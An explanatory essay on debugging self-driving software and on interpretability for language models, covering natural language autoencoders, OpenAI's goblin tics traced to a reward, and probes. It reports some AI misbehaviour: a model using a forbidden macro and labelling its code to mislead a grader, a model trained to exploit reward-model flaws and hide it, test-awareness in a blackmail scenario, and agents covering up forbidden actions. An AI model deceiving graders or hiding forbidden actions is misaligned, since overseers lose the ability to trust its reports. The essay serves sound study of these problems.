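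If the car passes this cyclist much too closely, an engineer can open the log and follow the cyclist through the stages. If the list contains no cyclist, perception failed. If the cyclist is on the list but the software expected them to ride straight when a parked van was about to make them swerve, prediction failed. If both stages were right, the planner accepted too small a gap, and the repair may only require changing a single number. The team responsible can test its repair on its own stage before the whole car is tested again. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a similar case, in which Waymo's engineers compare the objects in a scene with the ones their sensor module identified.

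The list also discards information. A cyclist who glances over one shoulder may be about to move across the lane, but the planner never receives that glance if the engineers didn't include a field for it.

An end-to-end network takes in video and produces steering and acceleration directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, see its advantage in optimising perception and planning together. After the same near miss, though, the log holds only the video, the steering commands and a vast number of activations. The commands would look the same whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist and still steered too close. Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, quotes an engineer, Muñoz, who says that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible". Engineers can still fix the fault without learning its cause. They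 can retrain the network on more clips of cyclists in similar positions, then replay the incident to see whether the car now leaves more room.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, answered this objection in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Engineers can prompt the same network to output other things, such as nearby objects, traffic lights or a 3D reconstruction of the street. If the cyclist is missing from that reconstruction, the network probably didn't register the cyclist. If the cyclist appears, the engineer knows the information existed inside the network, but not whether the steering used it.

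### Tesla's version 12

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires human supervision for most owners. According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". Tesla described the replacement as a single network "trained on millions of video clips" (quoted in Chen, *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*).

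Elluswamy conceded in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that Tesla used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug". It gave them up mainly because it couldn't write down what people want from a driver. One of his examples is a large puddle on a two-way road. A rule against entering the oncoming lane conflicts with a rule against driving through puddles, and the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the driver can see. He also said that the interface between perception and planning loses information, and that a single network's response time is more predictable.

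Tesla had trouble with stop signs under both designs. In early 2022, when it still wrote its planning rules by hand, it recalled about 54,000 cars because the software let them roll slowly through some stop signs, and it disabled the behaviour with an update. At a demonstration of version 12 the following year, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line, according to InsideEVs. The network had learned from human drivers, and Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of them stop. Tesla had no rule to switch off this time, so it had to remove the rolling stops from the training data, according to *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024). Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who run Mobileye, a rival that supplies driving systems to carmakers, argue that hand-written code and its bugs had merely moved from the car to the preparation of data, where bugs may be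 harder to find.

Tesla uses computing power to make up for some of the lost ability to debug. It trained a second network to generate realistic video from all eight cameras, so engineers can replay old failures with the latest software. Elluswamy showed a case in which the car had driven too close to a pedestrian and the newer network moved away earlier. In a later talk (*Ashok Elluswamy*, 2026), he said that this kind of simulation works well but "you have to spend a lot of money". Tesla can also draw on a fleet that produces about 500 years of driving a day. A company with few cars and a small computing budget would find it much harder to do without readable stages.

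### Mobileye's case for separate parts

Mobileye made its case before most customers had version 12. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argue that society should have a say in how a car trades speed against safety, for example on a street where a child might run out from between parked cars. Regulators could set that balance in a planner they can read, but would find it hard to dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" to repair, because trying to fix one mistake can damage something else the network had learned.

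Their 2024 article cites public data suggesting that Tesla's FSD version 12.3.6 drove about 300 miles, or roughly ten hours, between critical interventions, compared with the 10 million hours Mobileye discusses with carmakers. The estimate comes from a competitor, covers software Tesla has long since replaced, and counts interventions rather than crashes. The article's example of what it takes to remove rare faults is more useful.

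If a system has 1,000 hidden faults, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any hour, it will fail about once every million hours. To cut that to one failure every 10 million hours, engineers must remove 900 of the faults. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day will meet about one fault a day at first. Faults turn up less often as engineers remove them, so the job would take longer than the roughly three years that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate. With k faults left, the average wait for the next one is 1,000/k days, and adding up those waits from 1,000 faults down to 101 gives about 2,300 days, or more than six years.

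The same arithmetic applies to a modular system if its engineers also repair one fault at a time. Modules help only if a single repair removes many faults, or if repairs create fewer new ones. Both are plausible, but Mobileye reports no measurements of either.

Mobileye also explains why a company might train a network to identify objects even if nobody reads the result. An unusual farm vehicle appears at the side of the road much more often than directly in front of the car. A network that learns only from steering learns little from the roadside vehicle, because the driver doesn't react to it. If the network must also label every vehicle in view, it learns from both situations. The readable output can therefore pay for itself by reducing the amount of driving data the company needs.

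### Waymo, Wayve and the move to mixtures

Waymo now defends a position between Mobileye's and Tesla's. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses the industry's early collection of specialised parts as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo has merged these parts into fewer, larger models. But it warns against a pure end-to-end system, whose decisions are hard to understand, and Waymo checks every proposed path with separate software that applies physical limits and traffic laws. That software also uses AI, so it isn't just a list of readable rules. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, makes the related point that even the best models still invent things and a car can't start again after a mistake.

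Waymo trains its main model end to end, so training adjusts every part to reduce errors in the final path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts exchange learned numbers that people can't read, but the model also outputs a readable list of objects and road features. Waymo uses this list to check paths, give feedback during training and run simulations efficiently. The list is much more compact than video from every camera, so it may save computing power over billions of simulated miles, as well as engineers' time.

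Wayve, a British company, has made the strongest commercial case for dropping the modules. It wants to sell software to many carmakers, and hand-built stages would need rework for each vehicle and country. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* reports that Wayve's system can adapt to new cities and vehicles in weeks. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, is presenting an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, and doesn't say how long a modular rival would take. Norihiko Shirouzu reports that Wayve's network also produces a map of safe paths. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and suspects that the company plays down its modularity for investors, who gave it $1 billion in 2024.

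Carmakers have also been adding structure back. GM's *Compound AI* says that end-to-end systems are harder to validate because they are opaque, and GM adds constraints and rules of the road to a network that still learns end to end. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system for ordinary driving alongside a conventional one for safety. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's design as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms.

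### What the driving records can settle

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It claimed in December 2025 to have cut crashes with serious injuries more than ten-fold compared with human drivers.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its robotaxis began working without safety monitors in Austin in early 2026, according to *Ashok Elluswamy*. Elluswamy also said that Teslas using FSD travel at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven Teslas. That figure isn't comparable with Waymo's, because it mostly measures software with a person ready to take over, and owners choose when to switch FSD on.

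Regulators have found faults under both designs. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. Two months later Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported further violations after Waymo's first fix. The fault was simple to describe, but having readable objects evidently didn't make it easy to repair.

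None of this isolates the effect of legibility. Waymo uses lidar (laser range-finding), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and the two have expanded at different speeds and on different roads. Waymo also trains end to end, so its record isn't evidence for the old modular design. At the 30 miles an hour implied by Mobileye's conversion, 200 million miles is about 6.7 million hours, less than the interval Mobileye wants between failures. No company has published a fair test, which would put both designs in identical cars and record how often they failed and how long each repair took.

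### Written reasons that may not steer

Nvidia's Alpamayo models are another compromise. The model writes a short reason, such as slowing for a pedestrian at a crossing, and a second network then uses the reason and the camera images to produce a path. Nvidia trained the version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons. On difficult scenes, its average error over six seconds was 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that produced only a path.

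In simulations of 75 difficult scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which Nvidia presents as a 25% reduction, but the margins of error were two to three points. The score counting only at-fault encounters barely changed. Training on reasons probably improves the driving somewhat, but better driving doesn't mean the reasons are true.

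Nvidia's own tests show that a model's driving can differ from the action it states. A small version of the model took its stated action in 62% of cases. When Nvidia rewarded it only for good reasoning, another model's grade for that reasoning rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the driving matched the stated action in only 53% of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match to 85%, and the model's paths also moved closer to those of human drivers.

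In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasons influence its path. They replaced the model's reason with one for a different manoeuvre, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the results on one set of real driving events, with AutoVLA, a model from another company or laboratory, for comparison.

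| Model | Path change, reason deleted | Path change, decision rewritten | Path change, cameras blanked | Original paths that went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matches the decision in its text, but deleting the written reason changes the path more than rewriting the decision does, so the text describes the action better than it controls it. Alpamayo-1.5 drives almost identically without a written reason, but a false one moves the end of its path by about two metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

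The last column may underrate Alpamayo. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, but many of Alpamayo's stated reasons describe small nudges around an obstacle. A car can nudge right on a road that bends left and still end up on the left. Even so, an investigator who knew only the stated direction would have predicted the side no better than chance.

Other tests also find a weak link between a driving model's reasoning and its planning. Song, Huai and colleagues (*More Than Meets the Eye?*, 2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found little difference in planning scores. Removing information about the car's own motion and route worsened the scores much more. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (*CausalDriveBench*, 2026) asked 13 models what caused a car to behave as it did, and what would change if, for example, a green light turned red.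 Models that answered well did not plan noticeably better paths.

A developer can make the stated facts constrain the car's path by checking the path against them. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, some of them at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, had a language model state facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the next required stop. Ordinary code then rejected any path that contradicted those facts. An engineer could look up the cause of every intervention, even when the stated fact was wrong.

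The check raised the driving score on difficult scenes by 2.4 points out of 100. That was 2.0 points more than a control that altered the same scenes without using the facts, a difference that could be chance. With perfect facts from maps and human labels, this advantage was a clear 3.6 points, so the idea works if the facts are good enough. The language model's facts weren't yet, since it missed about a third of red lights in real images.

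The opaque baseline did far better. A learned component for choosing paths and another for keeping them consistent raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8 without using any stated facts. Adding a fact-based distance limit to this system raised its score by 0.3 points on difficult scenes but lowered it by 2.0 on ordinary ones. A company would therefore need to value the audit trail itself to justify the fact-based approach.

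Cars on the road may not write out reasons at all, because generating text takes time. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo as a teacher model that developers use to train smaller models for the car. Ashok Elluswamy likewise describes reasoning that Tesla can attach during training and detach afterwards. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a faster model may keep the better driving but lose the faithful reasoning. In that case, the buyer gets the accuracy gained from the reasoning but no explanation of the car's decisions.

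### What approval rules ask for

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which don't cover how driving software reaches a decision. NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and seeking recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. California requires these cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. An opaque system can meet this requirement, as it can EASA's recording requirement.

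Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to take full effect in 2027, requires approval before a car can legally count as self-driving. Its safety principles must be written with the aim of making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't require the software to explain each decision, but it makes a company answerable for how the car drives, lets the government demand information from that company, and provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents.

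UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires manufacturers to describe the system's functions and safety measures to the approval authority. The car must also record events such as when the system switches on or asks the driver to take over. The UN's broader rules on automated driving, in preparation since 2024, centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Neither a modular nor an end-to-end company has to show why the car chose a particular path, but a modular company can include separate test results for perception and planning in its safety case, while an end-to-end company has to rely more on simulation and miles driven.

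Being able to trace a fault also doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its permit. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from GM's subsidiary Cruise, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Within about five weeks, Cruise had traced the dragging to its collision-detection software and recalled 950 cars to change it. But California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state said the company had misrepresented safety information. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

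## Tracing two faults in commercial language models

An engineer with a modular car can work out which stage failed. Large language models have no hand-specified stages, so when one misbehaves, its developer has to look for the cause inside the network or in the data and rewards used to train it. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described such a search, in accounts published eight days apart. Anthropic read activations to find out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. OpenAI compared outputs and rewards to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins.

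OpenAI's search also counts as interpretability, but it didn't need a tool for looking inside the model, so it is a natural baseline for Anthropic's method.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. It uses three copies of one language model. The copy under study, called the target model, never changes. Researchers give it some text and record its activation at one token (a word or part of a word) and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

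They then put that activation into the prompt of another copy, the verbaliser, in a slot where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about it. The last copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original activation. The score for each attempt is

error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, writing several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with the smallest errors more likely.

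Researchers report overall quality as the share of variation that the rebuilt activations capture:

share captured = 1 − (average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Suppose an activation consisted of two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor returned 0.8 and 0.6. The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If every reconstruction had that error, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean was 0.4, the share of variance captured would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. Always guessing the mean would score zero. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

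A high score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would attend to in a passage. That alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from straying too far from the style of those summaries.

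Some evidence suggests that the resulting text describes things the target model uses. When asked to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit before the model had started that line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, along with related words. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

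### Russian replies to English prompts

In one of the faulty transcripts, the model replied in Russian to a user who had written in English and mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's text referred to Russian at words before "vodka", which had looked like an obvious trigger, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

They then searched the autoencoder's output for language names in five transcripts, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The name of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbaliser wasn't naming languages at random.

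The pattern suggested that the model was reacting to very weak clues about the user's native language. The researchers suspected that the training examples included pairs in which someone had translated the question into English but forgotten to translate the answer. A model that learns from many such pairs will predict Russian answers better if it can tell, from slightly odd phrasing, that an English question used to be Russian. The researchers later found data that matched this description.

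Finding the data makes the explanation likely. A firmer test would be to train one version of the model with those pairs and one without, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report doing this.

The autoencoder also helped diagnose a fault that looked like lying. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. According to the autoencoder's text, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The text mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone. They checked the first part of this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output.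 The distinction is useful because a developer would fix a habit of trusting mental arithmetic quite differently from a habit of deceiving users.

In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as an answer although it kept getting 24 in its written working. The main hypothesis of Anthropic's researchers was that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers attached. They had formed it before using the autoencoder, which then helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data.

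### Counting goblins

OpenAI first looked into its models' vocabulary in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

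Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked again, this time breaking the figures down by user settings. ChatGPT then offered several personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it.

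The Nerdy instructions could explain some of this, but not why goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning, which favours answers that score well. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once, because in 76.2% of the data sets it gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned these creatures.

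Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where this reward didn't apply. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy conversations to ordinary ones. Developers also reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training, which can strengthen a habit. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

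OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to GPT-5.5's standing instructions in Codex that banned talk of goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line also banned talk of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

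### Whether either company needed its method

The two cases can't show which method is cheaper, because neither company has published the hours or money its search took, and nobody has tried both methods on the same fault. The elapsed time doesn't help much either. OpenAI took about four months from first noticing the goblins to retiring the personality, but it wasn't investigating for most of that time because the habit looked harmless. Anthropic caught its fault before release, but a reply in the wrong language is much easier to notice than an extra mention of goblins.

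A cheaper search might have found the cause of the fault in Anthropic's model. The complaint alone was enough to suggest an obvious test that didn't require looking inside the model. An engineer could have run a language detector over every training example and listed those with an English prompt and a reply in another language. Some would have been legitimate, such as requests for a translation, but filtering those out is routine work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say whether anyone tried this first. If nobody had, the autoencoder may have saved less work than it appears to have.

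However, mismatched pairs were only one possible cause. A badly designed reward could also have favoured replies in another language, and a search of the training examples would have missed it. The autoencoder showed that the model's activations encoded the other language long before it replied. This made a learned association between English prompts and other languages more plausible than a slip at the moment of answering. The champagne test required only a changed prompt, so part of Anthropic's evidence also came from opaque debugging.

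Reading activations would probably have helped less with the goblin search. The fault involved a few words that anyone could count, and counting them by personality pointed almost directly to the reward. An autoencoder might have hinted at the same cause, because the text it produces sometimes refers to how a model expects to be graded. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a small automated routine) after being told not to, then added a label to its program saying it had used none. The autoencoder's text described the label as a way to mislead a grader. But a similar hint about the goblins would still have led OpenAI to its reward data, which it could search directly.

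OpenAI could do so because it had kept its training outputs and could match them to their scores. Keeping such records also costs money. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune, a company whose software tracks experiments and monitors models as they train (OpenAI, 2025). A fair comparison would include a share of that infrastructure in the cost of methods that don't use interpretability, although most of it would exist anyway because researchers need it to train models.

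### False statements

The autoencoder regularly gets facts wrong. For the rabbit couplet, its output attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, where it doesn't appear. Researchers can catch an error like this by rereading the prompt, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way.

Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much the accuracy of an autoencoder's text depends on the summaries used to start its training. They trained one autoencoder normally on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For another, they asked Claude to write false summaries, such as one claiming that a Latin American craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A different Claude model then checked both autoencoders' statements against the original passages. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which came from a different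 judge and aren't strictly comparable.

| Autoencoder | Share of variation captured | Statements judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about named things, 24% about details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The version that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, although more than 99% of its statements were implausible. Training on the rebuilding error also made the normal version less accurate than it was at the start, when 21% of its statements were plausible. One likely reason false summaries can still rebuild activations well is that most of the useful information is in the paragraph about the final token. The verbaliser usually quotes that token correctly even when it invents the rest. An autoencoder that learned only from that paragraph scored 0.67.

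The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial models. Anthropic's much better results for Opus 4.6 suggest that they don't. But the problem also follows from how the method works. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a text can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A false statement that always appears with the same activation is as useful to the reconstructor as a true one.

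Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found direct evidence of this gap. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. A developer that already knows what it is looking for may therefore get a more reliable answer from a probe. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation's usefulness and its invented content separately instead of relying on the rebuilding error.

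Anthropic's researchers allow for the errors by reading for themes and giving more weight to statements that recur over several tokens, which are more often true. The references to Russian formed a theme and recurred in this way. The researchers also needed the autoencoder only for a lead, which they could confirm or refute with the training data. A tool that is often wrong can still pay for itself in this role, as long as each wrong lead takes little work to check.

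It is harder to rely on the tool when no such check exists. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to estimate how often Claude's activations show signs that it suspects it is being tested. Such suspicion could make its test results a poor guide to its behaviour with customers. They found these signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate fell, as expected, when they made the tests more realistic. But they sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript, and on one test, in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, reading what the model wrote revealed more suspicion than the tool did. They acknowledge that a probe or a follow-up question to the model might also work, although the question relies on the model answering honestly.

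### What the autoencoder costs to run

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the compute used to train one autoencoder, built on Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. The main stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. This excludes the starting summaries and the researchers' time, and training an autoencoder for a model the size of Opus 4.6 would cost much more. But one autoencoder seems to work on several versions of the same model, so a developer can spread the cost over many investigations.

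The running cost depends on how much text the developer examines. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that costs $50. Five transcripts like those in the language case would cost $250, far less than a day of an engineer's time, but a million would cost $50 million. The tool is therefore much better suited to investigating a known fault than to continuous monitoring, for which probes are far cheaper.

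### Tests with a known answer

In the language and goblin cases, nobody knew the cause in advance, so nobody could measure how often each method fails. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem in an auditing test by planting the cause themselves. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

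AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out what connected the model's odd habits. Without access to the model's training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools, such as a sparse autoencoder. At those rates, a developer would need on average about seven or eight attempts per correct answer with the autoencoder, and more than 33 without it. The developer would also have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

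The test may slightly overstate how well the autoencoder works. The researchers changed the marking scheme from an earlier study to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old scheme gave it too little. They also read this model just before its midpoint, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. When they applied the autoencoder at the usual depth of two-thirds, its output referred to individual habits but never to the reward models behind them. An investigator with no earlier research to go on could easily have picked the wrong layer.

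A developer normally has its own training data, and the autoencoder helped less when agents could search such data. When they could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, and the autoencoder did help them. For a developer, then, the autoencoder is mainly useful for showing which part of a very large data set to search.

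A company that builds on an open-weight model can read the model's activations, but the original developer has often kept the training data private. Anthropic has released its code and ready-made autoencoders for several open models, so the company may not have to pay to train one. A simpler method might also be enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared single neurons in a customised model with the same neurons in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours without extra training or labelled examples.

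Older tools did poorly in tests of this kind. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether heat maps and similar explanations exposed them. The explanations could reveal that a model relied on a picture's background, but they didn't reliably identify mislabeled training images. People who were given the explanations and asked to judge whether a model was defective mostly relied on its predictions instead. A follow-up led by Adebayo, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), found that explanations worked badly when users didn't already know which false clue to look for, particularly if the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur.

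A verbaliser's text output is an advantage here because it can reveal a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it would have been hard to think of a question that led to the Russian finding. If they had asked a tool directly whether the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, a yes from the tool might have been only a guess.

Developers were the main users of explanations well before language models became big business. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. They found that most of the explanation tools in use helped engineers debug the models they built, rather than serving the people affected by the models' decisions. Newer accounts from developers follow the same pattern. For example, Ai2 (2026), a research institute that publishes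 its models' training data, described in September how the interpretability company Goodfire had used its tools and data to trace unwanted behaviour.

### What AI agents change

Codex did part of the goblin search, and AI agents ran every investigation in the auditing test. Agents can read an autoencoder's output as easily as they search training data, because both are plain text. Agents should therefore reduce the staff time either method needs, but they don't reduce the computing cost of producing the autoencoder's text.

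Suppose, with invented figures, that tracing a fault through outputs and rewards takes 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour and $500 of computing, for a total of $6,500. Reading activations takes 20 hours and $3,000 of computing, including a share of the cost of training the autoencoder, for a total of $6,000. If agents then do 90% of the staff's work at negligible cost, tracing the fault through outputs and rewards costs $1,100 and reading activations costs $3,300. Reading activations would then no longer pay for itself on this fault unless it found the cause more reliably or prevented an expensive mistake, such as training the next model on bad data.

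Cheaper agents could therefore weaken the commercial case for using interpretability to debug models, at least for faults that leave a trace in searchable data. Anthropic's interpretability team is nonetheless doing more of this work. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks completely towards research that could help with safety within 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about why they acted. OpenAI may see a similar need. It has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

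OpenAI had many goblins to count, could compare answers with and without them, and never relied on the model's own explanation for using the word. Unwritten reasoning therefore wouldn't have made the goblins harder to trace. It matters more for the incidents Lindsey describes, in which AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After a single break-in, investigators may have only one transcript. They can rerun the model with small changes, as Anthropic did with the champagne, but a rare action may not happen again in thousands of attempts. The activations from the original run may then be the best evidence available, and the $50 it might cost to read them would be trivial next to the cost of the incident.

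## Sparse autoencoders and probes at Google DeepMind and Rakuten

A company that wants to check every message its users send needs a method that costs almost nothing per message, whereas investigators can afford to spend $50 on the transcript of one serious incident. Researchers at Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and thought they might help with checking messages, among many other uses. They then found that a linear probe, one of the simplest baselines, did that job better. Google now runs probes in Gemini, its commercial language model.

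### Training a sparse autoencoder

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how DeepMind trained its autoencoders. An encoder turns one activation x, a list of a few thousand numbers, into a much longer list of features f. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those features:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The function σ sets every feature below a certain threshold to zero, so most features are off at any moment. Each column of W₂ holds the pattern that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂ when it is on. Training tries to minimise

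loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds λ for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with as few features as it can.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 3 and 4.1. The autoencoder could rebuild it perfectly with two features, one for each number. Or it could use a single feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5, which gives 3 and 4, with a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. If the penalty λ for each active feature is 0.1, the total loss is 0.2 with two features and 0.11 with one. Training therefore leads to the single feature, and the missing 0.1 can't be recovered from the features alone.

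The loss does not reward features that people can understand. Researchers hope that a short description will also be meaningful, and they try to label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

### What the Gemma Scope releases took

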